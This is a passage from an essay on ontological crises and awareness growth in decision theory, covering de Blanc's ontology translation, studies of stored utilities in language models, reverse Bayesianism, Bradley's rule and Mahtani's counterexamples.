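
Hill-climbing can stop at a map that no small change improves but that is far from the best one. De Blanc's program found several such local optima. Different starting points can therefore lead to different maps, so anyone judging a translation should check whether other runs imply different preferences. If all of them send the agent to the right end, their other differences may not matter. Even the best run shows signs of stopping early. By symmetry, the two middle locations of the old corridor should leak equally towards their nearer ends under φ⁻¹, but one leaks 0.014 and the other nothing.

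The method also needs both models to have the same actions and sensor readings, because the four terms compare them one by one. De Blanc leaves open what to do when an agent's sensors or motors change. Suppose the corridor agent received new motors with unlabelled controls, and its sensor reported only "end" or "not an end". A map that flipped the corridor would fit exactly as well as the right one, and an agent using it would walk to the wrong end.

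De Blanc's method takes too much computation for most realistic cases. A model with twenty independent yes-or-no features has about a million states, so a map between two models of that size has about a trillion entries. De Blanc calls the method ad hoc and impractical for large ontologies, and he has no version for continuous ones. It therefore can't handle the temperature agent his paper begins with.

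The remaining difficulty is that two states can play similar roles in their models but differ in what the agent cared about, and a faster computer would not solve this. If the agent wanted to be at old location 2 because a charger stood there, and the charger had no effect on its movements or sensor readings, φ would be the same wherever the charger turned out to be in the new corridor. *Ontology Identification Problem In Computational Agents* (2016), a University of Tartu thesis, argues that there are many problems here, which need different methods. Some concern the level of detail, and range from simple reductions to models with no common measure. Others concern physical or social context. The corridor is about as simple as a change in level of detail can be. A goal about who owns a house is much harder to translate, because ownership makes no difference to what happens when the agent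 opens the door.

Early readers raised similar doubts. In a forum discussion, *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents’ Value Systems by Peter de Blanc*, one commenter thought it premature to look for specific algorithms while so many philosophical questions were open. Another asked why de Blanc had chosen the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is not symmetrical. Its penalty is infinite for ruling out something that can happen but finite for allowing something that can't, so the search favours maps that spread probability across many states over those that concentrate it on a few.

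One could also object to searching for a map at all, because the evidence that persuades an agent to change its theory usually shows how the two theories are related. Special relativity came with a rule for combining velocities, which gives nearly the same answer as the old theory at low speeds. An agent that learned quantum physics as physicists did would also learn what temperature is in quantum terms, and could use that instead of comparing matrices.

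### What the old utilities leave open

Another objection is to composition itself. Take an agent on a line with positions 0 to 9, whose utility equals its position, so it wants to get as far along as it can. It then discovers that each position is really ten smaller ones, making 100 in all, numbered 0 to 99. If φ sends each new position to the old one that contained it, the new utility function rises only once every ten positions. The agent is indifferent between 90 and 99 and will stop at 90, though presumably it should want to keep going.

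The reply is that φ is stochastic, so the probabilities can shift gradually from one old position to the next, and the average utility then rises gradually too. In the corridor, if the old utilities had been 0, ⅓, ⅔ and 1, the new ones would be about 0, 0.33, 0.5, 0.67 and 1, with the extra location halfway between its neighbours. But this shows only that a smooth translation is possible. The search looks for the map that predicts best, and whether that map also gives sensible utilities depends on the case.

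Averaging also prevents any new state from being better than the best old state or worse than the worst, and smoothness does not fix this. For example, the traveller may realise that the bus might be abandoned halfway. The old outcomes had utilities between −2 and 1, so the translated utility of being stranded could not be below −2. The bus beats walking whenever that utility is above −3, so the traveller would take the bus however unpleasant being stranded was.

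One remedy is to consider every utility function on the new states that averages back to the old one, and to choose among them by further standards. For example, the designer might prefer functions that change little between neighbouring states, respect the symmetries of the new model, or can be computed by a short program. But someone has to supply these standards. If an agent dislikes risk with one resource and then discovers a second, its old utilities do not determine how much risk it should accept with the second. A realist can say that the agent already held some standard for such cases, and an engineer could check this claim by examining the agent's internals. If the agent held none, a designer who adds one is deciding what the agent will want.

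A designer can also build an agent that never needs a translation, by stating both its initial beliefs and its utility function in terms of one ontology. The agent then has no means of abandoning that ontology. Surprising evidence will either leave it more and more confused or lead it to build an elaborate model of the evidence in the ontology's own terms. A temperature agent of this kind would explain quantum experiments by strange arrangements of atoms. It would face no crisis, because its utility function would still apply to every state it could conceive of. But it might aim for states that no longer corresponded to anything its designer wanted, and the lack of a crisis could hide this. De Blanc's agent can abandon an ontology because its designer gives it several to choose from. So whether an agent faces the crisis depends on how its designer builds it.

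### Evidence from language models

Researchers have looked for stored utilities mostly in large language models, with mixed results. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, made 23 models choose between pairs of outcomes from a list of 500, such as receiving a kayak or a 10% fall in global poverty. They fitted a normal distribution of utility to each outcome, so that a model was more likely to choose an outcome the further its mean lay above the alternative's. The fit improved with scale, which by itself supports only the representational reading. They also trained linear probes to predict the utilities from the models' internal activations, and offered this as evidence of a real internal representation, but a quantity that can be read from activations need not cause anything. Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language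 Models*, tested for a causal role. In Gemma-3-27B, adding a "preference vector" to the activations for one task and subtracting it from those for another moved the chance of choosing the first from about 1% to 99%. This is the best evidence for the realist reading, but the same steering failed on a larger Qwen model, other directions also tracked preferences, and the values changed with the persona the model adopted. Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026), in *Value Leakage*, found some further support for realism in an exploratory test, where models put more effort into a money transfer when they favoured the recipient. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, fitted utilities that predicted 94.4% of held-out choices, then promised the models outcomes they ranked high or low as a prize for good writing. Judges preferred the work done for the high-ranked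 prize 51.2% of the time, no better than chance, although plain exhortation did improve the work. That favours the representational reading, as does *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026), where preferences fitted to one-off decisions did not carry over directly to strategic games. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, found that GPT-4o ranked lives by country when forced to choose but took a neutral answer whenever one was available, which counts against a stored ranking of lives. Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, had 20 models perform the tasks they chose and found that more capable models chose more coherently. They define preferences as dispositions to choose, so their result fits the representational reading without excluding the realist one. The same is true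 of the result in *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (2026), where Yamin, Tang and colleagues inferred from models' diagnoses how heavily they weighed each kind of error. These weightings explained much of the models' behaviour, but the models could not report them accurately.

Even if Gilg and colleagues are right about Gemma, what it stores differs from the utility function that de Blanc translates. De Blanc's agent has a list of states, each with a number, and a new state has no number until someone supplies one. Gemma computes a value from its representation of the task it is given, so it could produce a value for an unfamiliar task without a map between ontologies. The risk after an ontology change would be that Gemma no longer assigns high values to the same things, which an observer could detect only by comparing the new values with the old ones.

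## If there are only choices, find where they stop giving answers

On the representational reading, an agent has no internal utility function to translate, even if the agent is a machine that stores a table of numbers. Preferences are primary, and a utility function only represents them. Easwaran calls this the orthodox view in *Decision Theory without Representation Theorems*, held by both Savage and Jeffrey.

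Someone who thinks that a utility function merely summarises an agent's preferences, and that preferences are dispositions to choose, can argue that an ontological crisis is only apparent. An ontology change may make the old summary inapplicable, but it doesn't remove the dispositions. The agent will still choose between any two options, including new ones, so its preferences are never undefined. If those preferences satisfy the axioms, a representation theorem supplies a new utility function to summarise them.

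This argument depends on the behavioural view of preferences as well as the representational reading of utilities. If preferences are judgements, as Hausman thinks, an agent may have formed no judgement about a new option even though it would pick something if pressed.

How the agent makes its choices also matters. The argument works well for people who learn atomic physics and go on putting cups on tables, because that habit never depended on a theory of matter. De Blanc's agent, however, decides by looking up the utilities of the states in its model. Faced with states that have no utilities, it might stop, act at random or take the first action on its list. If it stops, saying that it prefers doing nothing to everything else would be a strange way to describe a breakdown. If it acts at random, it has no stable ranking, so there is no new utility function to find.

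### Utilities without worlds

Abram Demski, an AI alignment researcher, has made the most developed case that the problem comes from assigning utilities to the wrong things. In *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions* (2020), Demski argues against the view that possible worlds are complete physical configurations of the universe and that a utility function assigns each world a number a computer could calculate. On this view, an agent that cares about beauty needs a utility function that can compute beauty from an arrangement of quarks. If the agent adopts a new physics, the set of possible worlds changes and the agent has to rebuild the whole function.

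Demski prefers Jeffrey's framework, which assigns desirability to propositions. The theory doesn't need worlds, which would be propositions specific enough to settle everything, and Bolker's axioms assume that one can always add more detail. Tables and chairs have the same standing as quarks, since the agent infers both from its experience. The temperature agent could then keep the proposition "the region is at 20 degrees", with its old desirability, and add quantum propositions alongside it.

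This is an advantage if the old proposition survives, but it doesn't determine how desirable the new ones are. Suppose "20 degrees" has desirability 1, and the agent now distinguishes two kinds of quantum state that would make it true and thinks them equally likely. Jeffrey's formula requires their desirabilities to average 1. Both could be 1, or one could be 3 and the other −1. In the second case the agent will work to bring about one kind of state and prevent the other, although it values 20 degrees exactly as before. And if the agent can't tell which quantum states count as 20 degrees, it won't know how to pursue that goal.

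London and Mohseni (2025), in *Learning the Value of Value Learning*, build a theory of such splits. In their example, an arborist and a baker find a rare orange and think they must fight over it or divide it. Then they notice that one way of dividing it gives the arborist the seeds and the baker the rind, which suits both. To connect old utilities with new ones, London and Mohseni add a "refinement reflection principle", which requires the value an agent now places on an option to equal the value it expects, on average, to place on it after thinking harder. An arborist who values dividing the orange at 5 may expect to end up at 3 or at 7, with equal chances, and satisfies the principle whichever happens. The principle is an additional demand on rational agents that doesn't follow from their old preferences, and it doesn't determine what they will value after rethinking.

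Demski also argues that a utility function on worlds can be impossible to compute. For example, an agent might get utility 10 if it ever presses a certain button and −10 if it never does. No program can compute the utility of a history in which the button is never pressed, because it would have to check every day of an endless future. But the agent can estimate the probability that it will ever press the button, update the estimate daily, and act on it. A reviewer of the post replied with a case in which the time a randomly chosen computer program halts determines the day the button is pressed. The probability that the button is ever pressed is then also uncomputable, so assigning utility to propositions instead of worlds does not always help.

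The same reviewer agreed that changes of ontology are a real problem, but thought Jeffrey's framework offered at best a hint of a solution. A full solution would specify the language of the agent's propositions and how the desirabilities of those propositions change in response to observation. The reviewer also pointed to a rival theory, infra-Bayesian physicalism, which addresses the problem and keeps a utility function.

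Demski's case supports the representational reading less than its title suggests. Demski finds it hard to believe that people have even approximate utility functions, but easier to believe that they have expectations about propositions, perhaps even at the level of neurons. A realist could accept both claims, since the dispute is about what utilities attach to. The temperature agent still has to value the quantum propositions somehow.

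### How many rankings agree with the old one

An extension of preferences is a ranking of a larger set of options that agrees with the old ranking on the old options. Suppose an agent choosing a holiday ranks Cardiff above Bangkok and Bangkok above Amsterdam, and then hears of Dublin. Dublin can go above all three, below all three or into either of the two gaps, or it can tie with any one of them. That makes seven extensions, each complete and transitive. With a second new holiday there are 57 extensions, and with a third there are 535.

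Stronger axioms increase the number of possible rankings. If the agent must also rank lotteries by expected utility, with Amsterdam at 0, Bangkok at 0.75 and Cardiff at 1, then the old preferences, however detailed, are compatible with any utility for Dublin, and each value gives a different ranking of lotteries. For example, utilities of 0.8 and 0.9 both put Dublin between Bangkok and Cardiff, but at 0.8 the agent would give up Dublin for an 85% chance of Cardiff and a 15% chance of Amsterdam, and at 0.9 it would not.

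All seven positions for Dublin also meet Bradley's requirement that an agent be able to extend its preferences coherently. Bradley acknowledges that such principles require only consistency, and that the agent has to find out what to value by other means.

A defender of the dissolution argument can reply that the agent will have one of these rankings, and that we can find out which by offering it Dublin. That is enough to predict its choices. But to say that the observed ranking extends the old one, we also need to know which of the new options are the same as the old ones.

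### Which new act is the old act

De Blanc's corridor shows how hard this can be. In the four-location corridor, an agent at the left end can reach the right end by pressing "right" three times or by pressing it indefinitely, since the agent stays put once it gets there. The two policies end in the same place from every starting point, so if only the final location matters, they are a single act in Savage's sense. In the five-location corridor, however, they lead to different places when the agent starts at the left end.

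We could identify acts by button presses and require the agent to rank these as before. It used to want to be at the right end and was indifferent between all other locations. Four of its old policies would then lead to the following locations:

| Starting point and policy | Final location, old corridor | Final location, new corridor |
|---|---|---|
| Left end, press right three times | 4 | 4 |
| Left end, keep pressing right | 4 | 5 |
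| Right end, stay | 4 | 5 |
| Right end, press left once | 3 | 4 |

Starting from the left end, the agent was indifferent between pressing right three times and pressing right indefinitely. To stay indifferent, it must value new locations 4 and 5 equally. Starting from the right end, it strictly preferred staying to pressing left once. To keep that preference, it must value location 5 above location 4. It can't do both, so no ranking of the new locations preserves all its old preferences between button presses.

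The agent has to give something up, and under De Blanc's map, which assigns utility only to location 5, it gives up the indifference. That seems right, but mainly because we describe the agent as wanting to get to the end. If it had wanted to be three steps from the left end, it would have made the same choices in the old corridor, but it should now stop at location 4. An observer who knows only those choices can't tell which description to carry over.

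### What the agent would do and what it should do

Suppose a fault during the update makes the machine always walk to the left end of the new corridor. Its choices are consistent, and a utility function with 1 at the left end and 0 elsewhere describes them perfectly. According to the dissolution argument, the machine now prefers the left end and no further question remains, but its owner would say that the update had broken it.

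The representational reading allows this complaint, since a preference for the left end contradicts the old ranking once we match the ends of the two corridors. But suppose we match the old locations to new locations 1, 2, 4 and 5, and the machine goes to the new middle location and stays there. It still prefers the right end to the other three old locations, so its new ranking extends the old one, but hardly anyone would call that a faithful continuation of its goal. Predicting what an agent will do, checking that its new ranking extends the old one, and judging whether the extension is faithful are three different tasks, and the dissolution argument helps only with prediction.

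It doesn't help the agent itself. An agent deciding between location 4 and location 5 can't settle the matter by predicting its own choice, because that choice depends on the decision it has yet to make.

### Karni and Vierø's axioms

Karni and Vierø's theory of growing awareness is the best attempt to say, purely in terms of choices, what old and new preferences should have in common. If the traveller can take the bus or walk, and can be on time or late, their way of building states gives four:

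| | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 | State 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bus | on time | late | on time | late |
| Walk | on time | on time | late | late |

Adding "stranded" as a third consequence gives nine states, and adding a taxi as a third act instead gives eight.

Karni and Vierø then let the agent rank every function from states to lotteries over consequences, which here are bets on how the bus ride and the walk would turn out. If the agent never cares what a bet yields in some state, they call that state null and take the agent to regard it as impossible. The traveller may well treat being stranded on foot as null.

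At each level of awareness, the agent's preferences must satisfy the usual axioms of expected utility. One of them, monotonicity, will matter below. It requires that if the agent prefers one lottery to another, it prefers to receive that lottery in any state that it thinks possible. Three further axioms link the levels:

- Invariant risk preferences: the agent ranks lotteries over consequences that appear on both the old and the new list as it did before.
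- Awareness consistency, for new consequences: take two old bets and extend both to the new states, so that they pay the same as each other there. The agent must rank the extended bets as it ranked the originals.
- Projection consistency, for new acts: take two bets that differ in only two old states. After a new act splits those states, the agent must rank the corresponding bets on the split states in the same way.

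Karni and Vierø prove that an agent meets these conditions exactly when it maximises expected utility before and after the discovery, keeps its utilities for the old consequences (on a suitable scale), and preserves the relative probabilities of the old states. If P is the old probability function and P* the new one, then after the discovery of a consequence

P(s) / P(t) = P*(s) / P*(t)

for any old states s and t that the agent thought possible. They call this "reverse Bayesianism", because probability moves from the old states to the new ones in proportion, where ordinary updating moves it from states the agent has ruled out to those that remain. The traveller who learned that buses can be abandoned followed this rule, since heavy and light traffic remained equally likely and the old utilities did not change.

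When the agent discovers a new act, each old state becomes a group of new states with the same total probability. If the traveller gave State 2 a probability of 0.3 and the taxi splits it into two states, their probabilities must add up to 0.3 but can be in any proportion.

A third version of the theorem covers an agent that discovers no new act or consequence, but learns that an act can have a consequence it had thought impossible. For example, French doctors in Panama stood the legs of hospital beds in bowls of water to keep ants away, unaware that the mosquitoes breeding there carried yellow fever. In this version too, the states the agent already thought possible keep their relative probabilities.

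We can count what the theorem leaves open. Suppose the traveller thinks all nine states are possible after learning about being stranded. The nine probabilities must add up to 1, so only eight have to be chosen. The old ratios fix three of these, which leaves five free, along with the utility of being stranded. If the traveller discovers a taxi instead, seven probabilities have to be chosen. The old probabilities fix three of these, which leaves four free, and no new utility is needed.

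The paper denies that this is a serious limitation. It argues that Savage's theory doesn't prescribe an agent's initial probabilities either, but derives them from the agent's preferences between acts. We can derive the probabilities of new states in the same way, from the agent's preferences between acts on the larger set of states. This is a modest form of the dissolution argument. It takes the new preferences as given, and we can use the theory to check whether they fit the old ones but not to derive them.

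Chakravarty, Kelsey and Teitelbaum, in *Operationalizing Reverse Bayesianism*, add an assumption they call act independence. With it, the probabilities of the new events determine the whole revised distribution. Someone still has to supply those probabilities, and the assumption does not determine the utility of a new consequence.

Even learning where the new consequence ranks may not be enough to predict a choice. Chambers and Hayashi (2018), in *Reverse Bayesianism: A Comment*, show that when an agent discovers new consequences, the model permits arbitrary reversals in its preferences between acts, even if an observer knows how the agent ranks every consequence. Suppose we know that the traveller considers being stranded worse than anything else. If being stranded has a utility of −2.5, the bus scores −0.4 + (0.2 × −2.5) = −0.9 and still beats walking at −1. If it has a utility of −4, the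 bus scores −1.2 and the traveller walks. Schipper (2025), in *Confidence in the Prior and Reverse Bayesianism*, replies that their criticism applies to the way Karni and Vierø construct states, not to reverse Bayesianism itself. That may save the rule for beliefs, but the traveller's choice still depends on the utility of being stranded, which the old preferences don't determine.

### The axiom that keeps old utilities fixed

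Invariant risk preferences seems to be the axiom that carries over the old utilities. Before the discovery, the traveller was indifferent between being a little late for certain and a lottery with a 1/3 chance of arriving early and a 2/3 chance of arriving very late. The axiom requires the traveller to remain indifferent after learning that buses can be abandoned. According to *Rationalizable Screening and Disclosure under Unawareness* (2025), this axiom is implicit in research on games between players with different awareness.

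But removing the axiom makes no difference, because it follows from the consistency axiom together with the axioms of expected utility, as Dominiak and Tserenjigmid (2018) proved in *Belief consistency and invariant risk preferences*. In the case of new consequences, suppose the traveller prefers lottery p to lottery q. One bet pays p in every old state, another pays q in every old state, and both pay the same in the new states. By awareness consistency, the traveller still prefers the bet with p. The two bets differ only in the old states, so by monotonicity the traveller still prefers p to q.

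Anyone who rejects the conclusion has to reject awareness consistency or monotonicity, and there are cases against each. Someone who tastes a much better wine may stop caring about the differences between the wines they used to rank, which violates awareness consistency. The traveller may not mind being a little late if the bus has just stranded everyone else, which violates monotonicity. Neither person seems irrational. Awareness consistency is a reasonable definition of keeping one's old preferences, but it does not follow from them, since any old ranking is compatible with a new one that breaks the rule.

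Some experimental evidence supports the invariance of risk preferences as a prediction about people. Schipper reports that he and a co-author tested it in 2017 and could not reject it. However, their subjects became aware only of additional outcomes in some lotteries, a much smaller change than replacing one's picture of the world. Schipper also doubts that an agent should keep its old ratios of belief after learning that the list of possibilities behind them was defective.

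In 2020, Karni, Vierø and Quitzé Valenzuela-Stookey extended the theory to discoveries that rule out some of the old states. In their example, an injured athlete is considering a painkiller. He expects to compete next year without it, and thinks it would give him an even chance of being ready next month. He then discovers that the drug is so addictive that, if he takes it, he can't compete next month and may never compete again. He would have taken the drug before this discovery but now should not, because it can only leave him as well off as he would be without it, or worse. He still prefers competing next month to competing next year. Only one of the states he originally considered is still possible, the one in which he competes next year whether or not he takes the drug, so there is no ratio of beliefs left to preserve.

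To allow such reversals, the paper weakens awareness consistency so that it applies only to pairs of old bets whose payoffs match in every state now ruled out. The result is meant to cover scientific revolutions, and the paper mentions the Michelson–Morley experiment, which gave strong evidence against the aether that physicists had supposed to fill empty space. Which states an agent rules out after such an experiment depends on the theory it then accepts. The paper treats these theories as subjective and leaves them outside the model. It notes that Lysenko revived Lamarck's ideas about heredity in the Soviet Union long after the discovery of genetics, which others took to refute those ideas.

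The argument that old utilities carry over still works in the weakened theory if one old state survives, because the two bets can differ in that state alone. If no old state survives, the weakened axiom compares only bets whose outcomes match in every state the agent thinks possible, so any new preferences satisfy it. Invariant risk preferences can't fill this gap, because it applies only to consequences on both the old and new lists. So the model gives an answer only when the old consequences and at least one old state survive, and that answer is built into its assumptions.

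The theory easily covers the traveller who learns that buses can be abandoned. It covers the temperature agent only if someone first says which quantum states count as the old ones, because the agent's old states described atoms and its new list has none. This is the kind of translation de Blanc proposed, and a theorist who reads utilities as summaries needs it as much as a realist does.

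## Look for attitudes the agent already had to the new possibilities

The traveller's old ranking is compatible with any utility for being stranded, but it covered only outcomes the traveller had thought about. Someone who has never imagined a bus being abandoned may still be disposed to be horrified by it, or to shrug and walk the rest of the way. If such a disposition counts as an attitude, part of the traveller's new preference already existed, and an observer can try to discover it rather than construct it.

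Some philosophers deny that an agent could have had attitudes to the new possibilities before becoming aware of them. Elliott (2018), in *Unawareness and Implicit Belief*, takes an agent who is unaware of a proposition to be unable to entertain it, and so unable to believe it. Bradley likewise holds that agents can form attitudes only to propositions they are aware of. On this view, a rule for growing awareness can use only the agent's attitudes to the old possibilities.

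### Bradley's rule

Suppose someone thinks tomorrow will be cloudy, rainy, snowy or sunny, and either hot or cold, which makes eight possibilities. Then they realize the air may also be humid or dry, and the eight become sixteen. Bradley argues that finding one's categories too coarse is no reason to change one's confidence in them. If cold and cloudy weather had a probability of 0.2, it keeps 0.2, now divided between humid and dry. Philosophers call this kind of growth refinement.

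The other kind is expansion, in which the new possibility lies outside the old ones, as mist does if it excludes cloud, rain, snow and sun. Bradley agrees with reverse Bayesianism about these cases. If cold rain had a probability of 0.4 and cold snow 0.1, and mist gets 0.2, then cold rain falls to 0.32 and cold snow to 0.08, which keeps their ratio at 4 to 1.

In both cases, the rule is to keep the ratios between the old probabilities. Karni and Vierø derived it only for states, which exclude one another, but Bradley applies it to any propositions the agent had considered. He also extends the idea to preferences by asking the agent to conserve "all prior relational beliefs and preferences".

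### Tests with urns

People roughly follow the rule in simple settings. In *Reverse Bayesianism: Revising Beliefs in Light of Unforeseen Events* (2021), Becker, Melkonyan and colleagues showed 344 students in Heidelberg and Karlsruhe 20 draws from an urn containing 24 balls worth 80 tokens and 36 worth 190. The students estimated the probability of each prize, under a payment scheme that rewarded honest answers. The experimenters had told some students that the urn held exactly two prizes, and had warned the rest that new balls might be added. They then brought out a hidden second urn and drew a ball with a new prize, worth 15 tokens in some sessions and 375 in others. They emptied this urn into the first and asked for new estimates.

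The students lowered their estimates for both old prizes, by between 0.08 and 0.14 on average. According to Becker and colleagues' 2023 slides, the average ratio between the two estimates moved by less than 0.04 in each of the four groups. A significance test rejected the constant-ratio rule only for the students who had been warned and then saw the high prize, and a Bayesian test favoured it in all four groups. Only 68 of 343 students kept their ratio exactly constant, so the rule describes the average better than it describes individuals.

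In a second experiment, 174 students at Warwick made 30 draws from each of four virtual urns without knowing which colours were in them. After each draw, they estimated the probability of drawing each colour seen so far and of drawing a new one. The ratios again did not shift systematically when a new colour appeared. However, many students left all their estimates for the old colours unchanged, perhaps because a button let them refill their previous answers.

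These are easy cases for the rule. Adding balls to an urn doesn't remove any of the old ones, so anyone who uses all the information should keep the ratio, as Becker and colleagues point out. The experiments test whether people keep track of what they know, not what people should do when a new possibility bears on the old ones. The published version, *Revising beliefs in light of unforeseen events* (2025), includes a harder case in which a change of regime was possible, and participants eventually abandoned their old model for a completely different one.

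Schipper shows how even slight doubt could make an agent appear to break the rule. Suppose an agent is 99% confident that two events are equally likely and 1% confident that one is twice as likely as the other. When it becomes aware of a new distinction, there may be a hundred ways to extend the first view, each with a probability of 0.0099, but only one way to extend the second, with a probability of 0.01. If the agent always adopts the most probable view, it will switch to the second. Each view has kept its own ratios, but an observer sees the agent's ratio jump from 1 to 2. If the agent averaged over all the views instead of adopting one, its ratio would hardly move.

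### The other tenant and the other tails

The strongest objections to Bradley's rule come from two examples in Mahtani's *Awareness Growth and Dispositional Attitudes* (2021). In one, a guest is staying with Bob, who rents a room in his landlord's flat. The guest hears singing from the shower and thinks it equally likely to be the landlord or Bob. Since Bob is the only tenant the guest has thought of, the guest also gives "a tenant is singing" a probability of 0.5. Then it occurs to the guest that there may be another tenant.

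By Bradley's rule, "Bob is singing" and "a tenant is singing" must remain equally likely. But a tenant is singing if either Bob or the other tenant is, so the guest must assign zero probability to the new possibility that only the other tenant is singing.

In the other story, someone is about to watch the toss of a fair ten-pence coin and believes that the tails side always shows a lion. The person gives heads, tails and "the lion lands face up" a probability of 0.5 each, then becomes aware that some of these coins show Stonehenge instead. By the same reasoning, Bradley's rule gives Stonehenge a probability of zero.

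The table gives more sensible revisions. The figure of 0.2 for the new possibility is only an illustration.

| | Landlord / heads | Bob / lion | Other tenant / Stonehenge | Any tenant / tails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both stories, before | 0.5 | 0.5 | not considered | 0.5 |
| The singer, after | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| The coin, after | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.5 |

A second possible tenant makes it more likely that a tenant is singing, but a second possible engraving doesn't make it more likely that a fair coin lands tails. Yet the old probabilities and the logical relations between the propositions are the same in both stories, so any rule that uses only these must permit the same revisions in both. If it permits both revisions, it lets someone conclude from the existence of coins engraved with Stonehenge that a fair coin is more likely to land tails.

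Restricting the rule to propositions that exclude each other doesn't help. "The landlord" excludes both "a tenant" and "Bob", so all three would keep 0.5 and the other tenant would still get nothing. Steele and Stefánsson, in *Belief Revision for Growing Awareness*, suggest that the rule holds where the discovery is evidentially irrelevant to the two propositions being compared. Mahtani examines the definition in an earlier draft, which counts the discovery as irrelevant to any two propositions that both exclude the new possibility. The landlord and Bob both exclude it, so they stay equal while "a tenant" may rise, which is right for the singer. But heads and the lion both exclude Stonehenge, so they must stay equal too. If Stonehenge gets 0.2, heads must fall to 0.4, which is wrong for the coin. Steele and Stefánsson did not design the condition for cases like these.

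The table omits the old belief that the coin is fair, which distinguishes the stories. But adding it doesn't fix Bradley's rule, which would still require the lion and tails to stay equally likely. We would need a further rule for choosing which old beliefs to hold fixed.

The difficulty affects choices too. At first the guest is indifferent between winning £10 if Bob is singing and winning £10 if a tenant is singing. Once another tenant seems possible, the guest should prefer the second bet. Like the corridor agent, the guest can't keep all the old indifferences. Karni and Vierø's theorem gives a sensible answer to each story, but only after someone has decided how to describe the discovery. If the discovery adds a state alongside "landlord" and "Bob", those two stay equally likely, but if it splits the state "tails", heads and tails do.

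### Attitudes that show in surprise and in bets

Mahtani concludes that the old probabilities leave out part of the agent's state of mind. Suppose the guest turns on the kitchen tap, which disrupts the shower, and the singer shouts a complaint to the landlord on behalf of himself and Bob, his fellow tenant. A guest on a first visit to what looks like shared accommodation will be only mildly surprised. A close friend who has often stayed in the flat and has never heard of another tenant will be astonished. Neither had thought of another tenant before. If neither had any attitude to the possibility, Mahtani argues, we would have to accept that the difference in their surprise has no psychological explanation.

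We already attribute to people attitudes about things they are not thinking about. A sleeping person still has beliefs. A quiz contestant may know an answer that they can't recall but would recognise at once. Someone in denial may know the truth without admitting it to themselves. Mahtani thinks the guest's attitude to the other tenant is similar, and that it consists in, or causes, dispositions to be surprised and to accept or refuse certain bets.

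Whether this attitude counts as a probability depends on what probabilities are supposed to measure. The guest had no probability for the other tenant if probabilities measure conscious conviction, but may have had one all along if they measure betting dispositions, even though the offer of a bet would have brought the possibility to mind. Romanovskiy (2022), in *A-ha, I hadn’t thought of that*, gives a reason to look at dispositions instead of actual bets: a person who thinks gambling is immoral may never bet but can still have degrees of belief.

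If the guest did have such probabilities, ordinary updating can explain the revision. Suppose they were 0.45 for the landlord, 0.45 for Bob and 0.1 for another tenant, and the two figures of 0.5 reflected only the possibilities the guest had in mind. The guest then notices something in the tone of the singing that suggests a stranger, and that is 4.5 times as likely if the other tenant is singing as if the landlord or Bob is. Each of the three now has a probability of 1/3, so the probability of "a tenant" has risen from 0.55 to 2/3. For the coin, the prompt might be a glimpse of a different coin with Stonehenge on it. This raises the probability of Stonehenge given tails, but doesn't change the probability of tails.

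A person's probabilities sometimes shift when a new possibility occurs to them, even without new evidence. Mahtani has no rule for this and regards it as a general problem for theories of rational belief, because a philosopher who suddenly sees how three familiar propositions are related may also change their mind without learning any new fact.

Becker and colleagues' first experiment hints that choices can reveal attitudes that stated probabilities leave out. Of the 193 students who had been warned about new balls, 182 gave the two known prizes probabilities that added up to exactly 1, which left nothing for an unseen prize. But the lowest price at which the warned students would sell a draw from the urn averaged about 135 to 138 tokens, compared with 110 for the others. They seem to have hoped for something better than they had seen. The evidence is weak because people tend to ask more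 for uncertain prospects in such tasks, and because someone who has been warned isn't wholly unaware of new possibilities.

The guest's surprise could also be explained without a prior attitude. The close friend knows that Bob and the landlord share all their news, and may have worked out only on hearing the shout that an unmentioned tenant would be very odd. Someone who identifies attitudes with dispositions would say the friend had the attitude all along, because the friend was disposed to be astonished either way. A realist will want to know whether the agent stored an answer or would have had to produce one. An answer produced on demand may vary with the wording of the question, so an observer should ask in several ways. In Becker and colleagues' second experiment, participants gave significantly larger estimates after unpacking the unseen possibilities than when they had lumped them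 together. This counts against a single stored number, though seeing a new colour is also a reason to raise one's estimate of it.

Mahtani claims only that her account covers the sorts of unawareness Bradley describes, such as never having learned of a bus route, failing to recall something, or deliberately ignoring it. She does not apply it to radically new concepts, to what children learn, or to transformative experiences, which change what people care about in ways they couldn't have imagined.

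### Three accounts of what survives

How we should interpret Mahtani's stories depends on whether the guest's old opinion was about Bob or about a tenant. To decide this, we need an account of how an agent's old possibilities relate to its new ones. That account will also affect whether we count an option the agent has after the change as one it had before.

Steele and Stefánsson think growing awareness replaces the whole space of possibilities. In their model, a possibility is an assignment of "true" or "false" to each basic proposition the agent has thought of. Someone wondering what a cinema is showing might consider whether the film is in French, whether it is in German, whether it is a thriller and whether it is a comedy. If they then realise that the language may be hard or easy, every possibility must also assign truth values to those two propositions, so strictly speaking none of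 the old possibilities remains. "The film is a thriller" is still the same proposition, but it now corresponds to a different set of possibilities.

This can change what the person believes about the old propositions. If the cinema's owner is simple-minded, easy language seems likely, and if easy language goes with thrillers, a thriller becomes more likely than a comedy. A defender of the ratio rule could say that "thriller" now expresses a new proposition, so no old ratio has changed. Steele and Stefánsson reject this as ad hoc, and think it more natural to individuate propositions as the agent does. They conclude that there is no clear boundary between the beliefs a discovery affects and those it does not, and so no general way of making the smallest change. On their account, taking the bus can be the same option before and after the traveller thinks of being stranded, but the traveller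 need not value it as before, because the possibilities it covers have changed.

In *The Nature of Awareness Growth*, de Canson (2024) defends the opposite view, that there is one fixed space of possibilities and awareness grows by dividing it more finely. Someone who receives a wrapped book and has thought only of novels and poetry has three possibilities, because "something else" is always one of them. When they think of short stories, they divide "something else" into short stories and whatever remains. Every old proposition and option survives. De Canson notes that the question of what it takes to keep the same proposition in mind does not arise.

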